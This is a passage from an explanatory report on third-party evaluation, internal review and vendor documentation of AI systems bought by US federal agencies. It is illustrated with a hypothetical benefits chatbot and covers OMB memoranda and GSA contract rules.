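# Independent evaluation of AI systems: third-party review and compliance attestations under US federal policy

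## The parties to an evaluation and the words used for what they do

An independent evaluation of an AI system is an examination by people who did not build it, do not sell it and have no stake in the result. Buyers commission such evaluations because sellers know more about their products than customers do and want to make the sale. The practice predates AI. Lenders have long asked for audited accounts, and *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of American safety rules under which independent laboratories must test children's products. People who evaluate AI took most of their vocabulary from accountancy and product testing. The two fields use some of the same words for different things, which causes a good deal of confusion about AI evaluation.

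### A chatbot for benefit claimants

Suppose a federal benefits agency buys a chatbot from a reseller to answer questions about eligibility. Another company trained the underlying large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast body of writing to generate text. The reseller added instructions, a store of benefit rules and a chat window. Its bid included a bias report that found no cause for concern about unjustified differences in the system's outputs between groups of people or political viewpoints.

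The *developer* is the company that trained the model. A favourable result helps it sell the same model through other resellers, and an unfavourable one could force expensive rework. The *vendor* is whoever sells the system to the agency, here the reseller. It wins or loses the contract, and it may know little more than the agency about how the developer made the model.

The *agency* has reason to be sceptical because it will have to answer for the report if it is wrong. But an official who has promised a launch by spring wants good news about as much as the vendor does. The *evaluator* earns a fee and perhaps the next job. A NIST slide presentation on the subject describes the outside evaluator as having no interest in the sale but a financial interest in the assessment.

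The last party is the *affected public*, the people asking whether they qualify. They have no say in choosing the vendor or the evaluator. They get quicker answers if a favourable report is true. If it is false, a widow who writes in Spanish might be wrongly told that she does not qualify, never apply, and never find out about the mistake. A wrongly unfavourable report also harms her, because the agency then shelves a useful service.

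Honest sellers also lose when nobody can check claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that careful developers then pay for safety work while careless ones make the same claims at lower cost.

### First, second and third parties

Standards writers sort evaluators by their relation to the thing under examination. The usual definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish jointly:

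- **First-party** evaluation is work by the person or organisation that provides the thing. Designers, owners, investors and advertisers all count.
- **Second-party** evaluation is work by someone with a user's interest in it. Purchasers are the obvious case, but ISO/IEC also put consumer groups here, and regulators who act to protect consumers.
- **Third-party** evaluation is work by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest either.

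In NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* government appears separately, as a fourth party with its own role where regulation is involved.

According to ISO/IEC, an outside consultant who acts for the supplier and under the supplier's control is doing first-party work, not third-party work. If the reseller hired a consultancy, told it what to test and kept the right to edit the text, the agency has a first-party report. Likewise, if the agency, as the buyer, directs a consultancy's tests of the chatbot, the consultancy is doing second-party work.

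US AI policy uses these terms more loosely than the ISO/IEC scheme does. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) describes companies hiring a "contracted second party" to audit them, but under the ISO/IEC scheme that auditor could easily be a first party. Contract lawyers use "third party" differently again, to mean anyone who did not sign the contract. These labels are therefore of little use without a statement of who controlled the work.

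### What each kind of work produces

The easiest way to keep the words apart is to ask what exists at the end that did not exist before.

| Word | What the work produces | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A finding: a measurement or description of how the system behaves | Anyone |
| Review | A judgement on whether earlier work and its results are adequate | Anyone, unless a rule names the reviewer |
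| Audit | A reported conclusion on how far the system meets criteria fixed in advance | Sources disagree |
| Attestation | A signed statement that the system meets the criteria | Anyone; from a supplier it is a "declaration" |
| Certification | An attestation by a third party | Third parties only |
| Accreditation | A statement that an evaluating body is competent for a given task | Accreditation bodies |

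Carnahan and Phelps put these activities in order. First, someone examines the object and gathers evidence, and then someone decides whether the evidence shows that the object meets the requirements. Someone issues an attestation only after that decision, and later checks, which they call surveillance, keep it valid. Testing alone includes no attestation, so a bias report can contain many good measurements without anyone attesting that the chatbot meets any requirement.

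"Audit" needs the most care because definitions differ on whether an audit must be independent. Carnahan and Phelps quote an older ISO/IEC definition in which an audit is a "systematic, independent, documented process". In the 2020 edition, ISO/IEC dropped "independent" and kept only the demand for objective evaluation against requirements set beforehand. Goodman reserves the word for independent evaluations but grants that companies do audit themselves. An agency therefore cannot tell from the word on a report's cover who did the work or, as the accounting firm PwC pointed out in a comment that Goodman cites, how much work they did. "External audit" is safer. It means an examination by an outside body, against stated criteria, that ends in a reported conclusion.

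"Review" means different things in accounting and in federal AI policy. The glossary in O'Reilly's *Definitions of Terms*, taken from the American accountants' attestation standards, distinguishes a review from an examination: a review takes less work and ends in a "conclusion" rather than the accountant's opinion. In current federal AI policy, an independent reviewer is a person inside the agency who had no part in developing the system.

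An attestation does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee, according to an ISO/IEC caution reproduced in *Attestation*, a page in the glossary of the European data project Gaia-X. A self-attestation, signed by the party whose compliance is in question, suits some products better than others. Carnahan and Phelps say buyers generally use suppliers' declarations where a failure would do little harm, where penalties deter false claims, or where someone can pull the product from the market. The agency could switch off its chatbot, but it would have a much harder time finding the people the chatbot had already turned away.

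### The three parts of a compliance claim

Accountants define an assertion as a declaration about whether some *subject matter* is in line with some *criteria*, and *evidence* as whatever supports the assertion. The claim "Our chatbot is unbiased" identifies its subject matter only loosely and includes no criteria or evidence. To judge a vendor's report, a reader mostly has to work out the exact subject matter, the criteria and the evidence.

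The subject matter of the reseller's report might be the model as the developer supplied it, the reseller's standard product, or the chatbot with this agency's rules loaded into it. These can behave differently, and applicants will use only the last. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate the general mistake with a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but ignores its heating element, which is not enough for a buyer who wants to know that the pot is electrically safe.

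Criteria are harder to set for bias than for most product features. A standard for a water pipe can state the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it, but there is no comparable agreed threshold for fairness. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said in a comment quoted by Goodman that anyone who writes a bias standard may have to decide how much variation across race or gender is permissible. That is a policy choice, and if the agency does not make it, whoever wrote the bias report will already have done so.

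The evidence needed to support a claim depends on the kind of claim. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms claims about things that have already happened, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. For example, "The model gave equally accurate answers in English and Spanish in our March test" needs verification, while "The chatbot will treat your applicants fairly" needs validation, for which the March test would provide only part of the evidence.

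It helps an agency to get a vendor's claim in writing. Under *AT Section 101*, an attestation standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, an accountant should ordinarily obtain a written assertion. Without one, the accountant may still report but should restrict who uses the report. If a vendor refuses to write down exactly what it is claiming, the refusal is itself useful information for the agency.

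### Independent in fact and in appearance

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, gives the fullest American treatment of independence in its manual, known as the Yellow Book. GAO wrote it for auditors of government programmes, so an AI testing firm need not follow it unless a law or contract requires it to. The current edition, *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), applies to attestation work for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

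GAO's *Independence*, a section of the manual, distinguishes two kinds of independence. Independence of mind, or independence in fact, is a state of mind in which nothing compromises the auditor's professional judgement. Independence in appearance is the absence of circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt that judgement. An evaluator married to one of the developer's managers may be fair, but outsiders cannot tell. Another evaluator may have nothing to disclose and still be biased in favour of chatbots. GAO requires both kinds, which is sensible because the people who rely on the work can see only independence in appearance. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* gives the example of an auditor enrolled in a federal loan programme, who should not audit that programme. GAO asks its own analysts and auditors to attest to their independence biweekly.

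GAO distinguishes the engaging party, who asks for the audit, from the responsible party, who answers for its subject matter. When these are different parties, GAO requires the auditor to be independent only of the responsible party. For example, when a department has auditors check whether contractors kept to their agreements, the auditors must be independent of the contractors. Under this rule, a firm the agency hires can be independent of the reseller, even though ISO/IEC would call the firm's work second-party if the agency controls it. However, if the agency's own staff supplied the benefit rules the chatbot consults, the agency is responsible for part of what the auditor is examining, and the auditor arguably needs to be independent of the agency as well.

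### Independence without competence or access

Suppose the agency hires a regional accounting firm to check the bias report. The firm has never worked for the developer or the reseller, owns shares in neither, and would lose nothing by reporting unfavorable findings. It has also never tested a language model, and it has the same chat window to work with as any applicant.

The evaluator's staff type in 200 questions, half in English and half in Spanish, find the answers equally polite in both languages, and report no bias. They ask each question only once because they don't know that an LLM can answer the same question differently on a second try. They don't compare the answers with the benefit rules. They also can't see the reseller's hidden instructions or learn that the developer switched to a new version of the model halfway through the week. Their report is close to worthless, even though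 nobody lied or pressured them.

Brundage and colleagues write that companies have the access needed to evaluate their own systems but lack credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack access. Goodman found internal evaluations valuable and more mature than independent ones, but thought they were unlikely to be enough, because people may be more forgiving when they evaluate themselves. A software trade group told her agency that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they were forced to disclose the results.

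### The NTIA report and what followed it

Goodman wrote her report for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. Much of this vocabulary entered American AI policy through NTIA. In April 2023 the agency asked the public 34 questions about holding companies accountable for AI, and it received more than 1,400 comments, most of them from individuals. The finished report, released on 27 March 2024, called for independent audits of high-risk systems (NTIA, 2024).

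Goodman treats accountability as a chain in which information about a system makes independent evaluation possible, and evaluation holds someone to account only if it leads to consequences such as liability, regulation or lost sales. She recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluation of high-risk systems as needed, and that the government require its suppliers to adopt sound assurance practices for the AI they use in their contracts.

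Businesses objected that there were too few standards and that audits were too expensive. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology arm put the cost in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Others replied that this was small compared with the cost of developing the systems. Goodman conceded that the government might not yet be able to require audits of every high-risk system because the field was immature, but expected that requirements would make the field mature faster.

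The report was not binding, and it drew on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In April 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) replaced the Biden-era guidance on federal AI with two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. That December it added M-26-04, on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality in the language models agencies buy. OMB assigned testing and review to the agencies themselves and did not take up NTIA's call for outside audits.

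Researchers have developed the vocabulary further than the government has. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true, "evaluation" for any measurement or analysis of a system or the organisation behind it, and "assessment" for either or both. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a prototype process, with an interview protocol for each stakeholder and a report template that borrows from business accounting.

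### What the agency needs to ask

The agency still has a favourable bias report on its desk. Before relying on it, somebody there needs answers to these questions:

1. Which system did the authors test: the developer's model, the reseller's product, or the chatbot with this agency's rules in it? Which version?
2. Who did the testing, who paid, and who could change the text before it went out?
3. What did the authors count as bias, how much difference did they allow, and did they decide before they saw the results?
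4. What questions did they put to the system, and had the developer or the reseller seen those questions beforehand?
5. What could the testers see besides the answers?
6. Have they tested language models before, and do they know benefit rules well enough to recognise a wrong answer?
7. Does anyone sign a statement that the system meets a requirement, and what happens to the signer if it does not?
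8. What have the developer and the reseller changed since the test?

The reseller may be unable to answer several of these, because it did not train the model and may not control when the developer updates it. Brundage and colleagues argue that if a company builds on someone else's frontier model (one at or near the state of the art), an audit of that company is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. The agency may have to take its questions to the developer, with which it has no contract.

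## Independent review inside a federal agency

Before a federal agency uses AI for decisions that seriously affect people, an independent reviewer inside the agency must read the agency's assessment of the system. An auditor might question the reviewer's independence, because the reviewer works for the agency that wants to use the system and has no power to stop the agency from using it.

### The 2024 rule

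The requirement goes back to memorandum M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Agencies using AI with significant effects on safety or rights had until 1 December 2024 to adopt a set of minimum practices or stop using it. An agency first had to write an impact assessment describing the system's purpose, risks and data, and test the system under conditions close to real use. The next step was to "independently evaluate the AI".

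The evaluators only had to read documents, including at least the finished assessment and the test results. The agency could assign the evaluation to its Chief AI Officer (a senior official every agency had to name), an AI oversight board, or an office that already did testing, as long as the evaluators had not been directly involved in developing the system. They had to make sure that the system worked as intended and that its expected benefits outweighed its risks. The agency then had to make the evaluation part of an existing approval process, such as the authorisation a federal computer system needs before it goes live.

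The agency had to test the system again at least once a year and after any significant modification. An internal authority not directly involved in developing or operating the system had to take part in that review.

### What changed in 2025

In April 2025 President Trump's OMB rescinded that memorandum and put *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, in its place. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared the two and found mostly continuity. Friedler contributed to the first memo, which may make her quicker to see its influence on the second. The new text is about a third shorter. OMB dropped the duty to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, the option to ask for a human instead of the AI system, and the words "equity" and "bias". It kept the rule that agencies must follow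 the minimum practices or stop using the system.

Friedler and Selbst count independent review among the practices found in both memos. That is true, but OMB rewrote it:

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | The Chief AI Officer, an oversight board or a testing office | A reviewer within the agency |
| What they review | At least the impact assessment and the results of real-world tests | The impact assessment |
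| Who is excluded | Any authority directly involved in development | Anyone involved in development |
| What happens to the findings | The agency builds the evaluation into a release or oversight process | Comments go into the assessment file and to the official who accepts the risk |

In 2024, reviewers had to decide whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and OMB told agencies not to use AI that failed that test. Reviewers now have to "identify any potential concerns or gaps", which is a much weaker requirement. The new version has one clear advantage, which is that a named official has to sign and must have the reviewer's comments when deciding.

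### Whether the chatbot counts as high-impact

This applies only to *high-impact* systems, meaning those whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on things such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. OMB lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI's output serves as such a basis, including the "ability to apply for" critical federal benefits. An official who thinks a listed use falls outside the definition must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer can overrule the official, and the agency must publish a summary of the determination.

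The agency should treat the chatbot as high-impact. The head of claimant services might object that the chatbot decides nothing, because a caseworker rules on every application and never sees the chat. OMB accepts that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the decision. But if a widow reads that she does not qualify and never applies, no caseworker sees her case, so the chatbot's answer determines the outcome. OMB lists the ability to apply separately from the ruling on an application, and warns that AI can create risks even when nobody notices that a decision took place.

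Other agencies have taken narrower views. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reported that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. Yet pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses. OPM's reading holds only if the AI's output is not a principal basis for the hiring decision, which is hard to know without watching how recruiters use it. Froude (2026), in the opinion piece *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, accuses the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) of avoiding the label by pointing out that a human reviews the output. But OMB says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

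### From testing to signature

Once the agency accepts that the chatbot is high-impact, OMB requires these steps before launch:

1. **Testing.** The agency tests the system in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use, and plans how to reduce the risks. It has no access to the model's code or training data, so it may put questions to the chatbot and observe the answers, or send test data to the reseller and get results back.
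2. **Impact assessment.** Staff write down what the chatbot is for and how it compares with the existing service, such as a telephone line. They also cover the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and when they will reassess the system.
3. **Independent review.** Someone in the agency who had no part in development reads the assessment and identifies concerns or gaps.
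4. **Delivery.** The reviewer's comments go into the assessment file and to the official who will accept the risk.
5. **Signature.** That official signs.

After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, take feedback from users and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this for their high-impact systems, and must safely stop using any system that does not comply.

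### How much independence the reviewer has

The reviewer does not have to try the chatbot, and OMB does not require her to know anything about language models. If the testers asked each question only once, or did not test it in Spanish, she will find out only if the assessment says so or she thinks to ask.

The ban on reviewers who were involved in development also has little force when an agency buys a finished product. The developer and the reseller built most of the chatbot, so the official who wrote the requirements and picked the reseller was arguably never involved in "development". Read literally, the ban would let him review his own purchase. Staff who wrote the benefit rules that the chatbot uses would be harder to clear as reviewers.

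The reviewer also has no veto. If she reports that the chatbot misstates the income limit in one answer out of ten, and the official receives her comment and signs anyway, the agency has still met the review requirement. OMB separately tells agencies to stop using high-impact AI when proper mitigation is impossible, but it does not let the reviewer decide when that is the case.

OMB wants agencies to let officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to choose the person accountable for the programme's results. For the chatbot, that is probably the head of claimant services, who promised a launch by spring. Friedler and Selbst describe how Canada, by contrast, uses a questionnaire to give each government system a risk score, with higher scores requiring approval from more senior officials. At the top level, the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB, decides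 instead of the department.

The Chief AI Officer also has a conflict, because this official must both promote AI adoption across the agency and set up the process for independent review. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) manual makes a single official responsible for establishing independent reviews, overriding colleagues who say a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, and certifying pilots that skip some of the minimum practices.

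Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a review by an agency employee is first-party work because she is checking a document her own employer wrote. She would also fail GAO's rule for auditors, which requires independence from whoever is responsible for the subject matter. Her review can still be useful because it leaves a written record. If claimants are later harmed, an official who ignored a warning will have to explain that to an inspector general.

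### The case for keeping review inside

Reviewers inside an agency know its work, so a benefits specialist will spot a wrong answer about survivors' payments that a testing firm would miss. Friedler and Selbst note that leaving the details to agencies puts people with relevant expertise in charge, such as health professionals for medical AI. They also note that OMB's one technical office could never oversee the more than two thousand AI uses that agencies reported in 2024.

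OMB made a similar argument in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which answers 208 public comments on the 2023 draft of M-24-10. Some commenters wanted to fold the AI checks into FedRAMP, the government's central security approval for cloud services. OMB refused because AI risk depends on context. A program that summarises news articles needs different tests from one that summarises veterans' applications for benefits. This is a good argument against a single central approval but a weaker one against outside reviewers, who could test a program in its context if the agency gave them access.

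Internal review is also quicker to arrange, since the agency need not run a competition and sign a contract, and it keeps sensitive material within the agency. When commenters asked OMB to make agencies publish their AI documentation, OMB declined, citing existing limits on the release of law-enforcement information, personal data and internal deliberations. The argument for confidentiality has some merit at a tax or benefits agency, but confidentiality also prevents claimants from reading the review.

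Supporters can also point to clear accountability, because one official signs and cannot blame a consultant, but that only matters if somebody checks. Commenters wanted OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance. OMB replied that it had several ways to oversee agencies and saw no need to commit to particular penalties in advance.

### Waivers and pilots

An agency can legitimately skip the review in two ways, the first of which is a waiver. The Chief AI Officer may waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary. OMB added the yearly certification and public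 summary in 2024, after commenters complained that these officers had too much discretion, and kept both in 2025. Missing a spring launch is unlikely to justify a waiver for the chatbot.

An agency can also avoid independent review by running a pilot, which is much easier to arrange. OMB exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are "of limited scale and duration", without saying how large or how long. The Chief AI Officer must certify the pilot, people must be able to opt in or out "when possible", and the agency must apply the practices "where practicable". The agency could therefore run its chatbot in two regional offices for three months without an independent review. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since a trial with real claimants produces evidence that no laboratory test can. But a wrong answer is as bad for a claimant during a pilot as it is after the launch.

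### What agencies have done

Agencies had to publish a compliance plan by the end of September 2025. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* found about 20 of these plans. All but three described how the agency would handle waivers, and none reported having granted one. The National Archives promised to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. The plans were statements of intent, made six months before the compliance deadline.

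When the deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired or pulled back four others. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory, the list of AI uses that agencies must publish, recorded that nobody had completed the independent review. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither posted an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop.

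Some agencies reclassified systems instead. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that a records system was not high-impact, and the Department of Energy decided the same about two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory. They may well have been right, since a general office assistant is seldom a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Still, reclassifying a system is enough to remove the requirement for independent review. Energy also had one of the few waivers that FedScoop found, which waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos. The department had classed that tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

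Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, have since examined the records behind the AI inventories. In September 2026, the IRS's inspector general reported on five AI uses, four of which had no testing documents (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). IRS managers said staff had checked the data but had not prioritized documenting the checks. That may be true, but a reviewer who works from documents would have had almost nothing to read. The IRS promised impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November, seven months after OMB's deadline. In June, the same watchdog had said the IRS should develop a way to gauge the accuracy of its debt-collection chatbots (Glover, 2026, *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*).

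The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses in its inventory. Its inspector general later called for better classification of such uses and for an AI governance board, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). An agency that lists no high-impact systems has nothing to review, so an outsider can learn very little from its clean record.

GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the department fell short of even the administration's minimal standards. A new department directive lets the Chief AI Officer waive any of the directive's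 requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. OMB's conditions for waiving the minimum practices would presumably still apply.

All this evidence concerns whether agencies did the paperwork. It shows little about how good the reviewers were, because OMB does not require agencies to publish the reviewers' comments. Many systems also never reach the public lists. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that of the IRS's 126 AI uses in June 2025, 65 were too sensitive to report publicly or were exempt as research. GAO has also asked OMB for more guidance on how to evaluate and audit AI models, ExecutiveGov reported.

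### A reviewer for the chatbot

Suppose the benefits agency picks a reviewer from the office that rechecks a sample of eligibility decisions. She knows the rules and does not report to the head of claimant services. She reads the impact assessment and finds two gaps. The reseller's bias report covers the developer's model but not the chatbot with the agency's rules loaded into it. The agency's testers asked 300 questions, none about survivors' benefits.

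She writes this down, and the head of claimant services can sign the same afternoon without replying or fixing anything.

The agency can ask for more than the minimum, and OMB encourages agencies to develop their own practices. It could let the reviewer test the chatbot with questions she writes herself. It could also require the official to answer each of her comments in writing before he signs, and send any dispute to someone who has not promised a launch date. These steps would cost little and make her review far harder to ignore.

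She also needs to know when the model changes. The impact assessment must include procedures for reassessing the chatbot after a significant modification, but the developer may update the model without telling the reseller or the agency. The agency can only fix this by requiring notice in the contract.

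## Testing and vendor documents when an agency buys AI

The benefits agency has the most leverage over the reseller before it signs a contract, and two OMB memoranda cover what it should ask for then. In April 2025 OMB told agencies to secure the right to test the AI they buy, and in December it told them which documents to collect about language models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared purchasing contracts, has since written a standard AI clause that took effect in October 2026.

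### The agency's right to test

The April memo, M-25-22, is OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts that an agency renews or extends after that date. It excludes common commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. The memo covers the chatbot because AI is the chatbot's main function.

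Before choosing a product, agencies must test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable", and they should consider building a test environment on their own networks. Where practicable, they must also tell bidders if the planned use is likely to be high-impact, so bidders know they will have to supply information for the impact assessment.

After the award, the contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter. OMB sets these rules for what it calls independent evaluations, though it never defines "independent":

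- The agency must use test data that it has defined itself. The vendor should not have access to the data, which should be as close as possible to what the system will handle in real use.
- The vendor must give the agency the access and time it needs to finish.
- The agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, "when most appropriate". It must then monitor the work closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.
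- The contract must describe the vendor's own testing procedures. It must not stop the agency from sharing the vendor's methods and results internally.

To test the chatbot, staff could take 300 real questions from the agency's telephone line, remove the names, translate half the questions into Spanish and have eligibility specialists write the correct answers. If the reseller saw the questions in advance, it could fix the chatbot's answers to those 300 and leave every other mistake in place. The chatbot would then get a high score, but the agency would learn almost nothing about how well it answers claimants' other questions.

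Keeping the questions hidden is difficult because once staff type them into a chatbot that runs on the reseller's or the developer's servers, both companies may have them in their logs. The first round is still a fair test, but a second round with the same questions may not be. The agency can reduce the problem by running the chatbot on government systems, keeping some questions in reserve, or forbidding both companies to use the questions for anything except answering them.

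Letting the vendor run the tests is the weakest option, mostly because of the words "if practicable". Suppose the reseller reports that the chatbot answered 97% of English questions correctly and 96% of Spanish ones. To check that, the agency needs the questions, the answers, the scoring rules, the model version and how many times the testers asked each question. The agency should be slow to accept that handing this over is impracticable if the reseller ran the tests, since it then has all of it. But a reseller that is only passing on the developer's results may not have it.

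### Two principles for language models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It contains two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that agencies buy:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully and "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". It must admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or conflicting.
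- Ideological neutrality: models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

OMB's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), explains how to apply the order. It covers any language model an agency buys, including one inside a larger product. It exempts national security systems, as well as models that agencies get under a free open-source licence, though agencies should still check those models before using them.

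Staff can test a benefits chatbot for truth-seeking fairly easily by comparing its answers with the benefit rules. Neutrality is harder to test. Testers can give a model matched pairs of political questions and look for a slant, but they can't tell from the answers whether the developer intended it. Evidence of intent is more likely to be in training records and the model's standing instructions.

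OMB accepts that one principle may matter more than the other for a given use. Its example is a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, where truth-seeking probably matters more. Truth-seeking probably also matters more for the chatbot, since few claimants will ask it about politics.

The principles also cover only part of what the agency means by bias. A vendor could show that its model treats liberal and conservative questions alike without checking whether Spanish speakers get worse answers about survivors' benefits. OMB says vendors will sometimes need to compare performance across languages, but the agency has to ask for the comparison.

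### What the vendor must hand over

M-26-04 requires agencies to request four items whenever they seek bids for a language model. Agencies may ask for more if they need it to judge whether the model meets the principles.

| Item | Request | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Required | Uses the developer considers appropriate or inappropriate |
| Model, system or data card | Required | Often a summary of training, known risks and test scores |
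| User resources | Required | Tutorials, developer guides and similar help |
| Feedback mechanism | Required | A way to report outputs that violate the principles; a general inbox is enough |
| Training and instructions | Optional | Steps that affect accuracy, standing instructions, content filters, attempts to provoke biased output, work done abroad, changes made to satisfy other governments |
| Evaluations | Optional | The vendor's own bias tests, with results and methods, and benchmark scores |
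| Customer controls | Optional | Tools for adding instructions, comparing outputs or making the model cite its sources |
| Changes by a reseller | Optional | Instructions, filters or further training that the reseller added |

The agency should ask for all eight items. OMB notes that public-facing models may need extra documents. The last item is particularly important here because the developer's model card describes the model before the reseller added instructions and a collection of benefit rules.

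The agency may not get everything it asks for. OMB acknowledges that the information a reseller can provide depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. It also advises agencies, where practicable, not to require vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. The documents should instead show what the vendor has done to manage risks.

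OMB says agencies should identify the relevant requirements in the contract as "material to eligibility and payment". This makes it easier for the agency to terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation, and it could matter if the vendor has lied. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026 and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, though terms in contracts already signed would presumably stay in force.

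M-26-04 requires the agency to get enough information from the vendor to decide whether the model complies. That information can consist entirely of the vendor's own statements. M-26-04 does not require a third-party audit or any testing by the agency.

### Hickok's objection

Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, thinks M-26-04 leaves vendors to evaluate their own models. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supports the memo's principles but argues that OMB did too little to find out whether models follow them. She contrasts the memo with M-25-22, in which OMB does call for independent evaluation.

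Hickok's best example is the model card, which OMB requires without setting a minimum level of detail, so a vendor can comply with a few general paragraphs. She reports that the developer xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, and that its card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". Her group had warned OMB about Grok's conspiratorial answers and about answers that appeared to cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll, but agencies continued to expand their use of Grok.

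She also distrusts benchmark scores, because AI companies write many of the popular benchmarks and can tune their models to do well on them. Complaints are another weak point, because a user who reports a false answer often reaches only the vendor, who decides whether to act. Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the big developers had signed theirs before the memo came out.

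OMB wrote M-26-04 to complement M-25-22, whose testing terms still apply, so the agency buying the chatbot has to follow both. It must collect the documents, and its contract must also let it test the system with questions that the vendor should not see. Hickok mentions the link between the memos, but a reader could come away from her article mistakenly thinking that the government has to take the vendor's word for everything.

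Still, the reply is only partly convincing. M-25-22 excludes common commercial products, while M-26-04 covers any purchased language model, so an agency may have only the vendor's documents for an AI assistant inside ordinary office software. M-25-22 also does more to secure the right to test than to ensure that testing happens. An agency can write the right into its contract, let the vendor do the testing, and accept a summary on the ground that anything more was impracticable. Hickok is also right that neither memo requires anyone outside the agency and the vendor to look at the results.

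### Cost and trade secrets

Hickok anticipates the objection that these checks will slow purchases down. She answers that some delay is justified because AI can wrongly end someone's benefits or help get the wrong person arrested. She interviewed more than 20 public purchasing officials, and all agreed that evaluations should be independent and happen before deployment. Their view deserves some weight because they would have to do the extra work, though she does not report what they thought it would cost.

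The staff time needed to test the chatbot depends mainly on how much of the work the agency can reuse. Writing 300 questions and checking the answers takes eligibility specialists away from claims for some weeks. Rerunning the questions after an update takes much less time if the reseller provides a way to submit them automatically.

Hickok says vendors should not be able to use trade secrecy to block scrutiny of products that affect people's rights. OMB is more accommodating to vendors, and its position seems reasonable for this purchase. The agency can check whether the chatbot misstates an income limit without seeing the model's weights, but it needs the reseller's instructions to the model and a description of how the developer tested for bias. A vendor might call those confidential, but the agency can still read them if it promises to keep them confidential.

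### GSA's contract clause

On 6 March 2026, GSA published a draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Contractors disliked it, and GSA published a revised draft in the Federal Register on 17 June. The notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, invited comments until 3 August.

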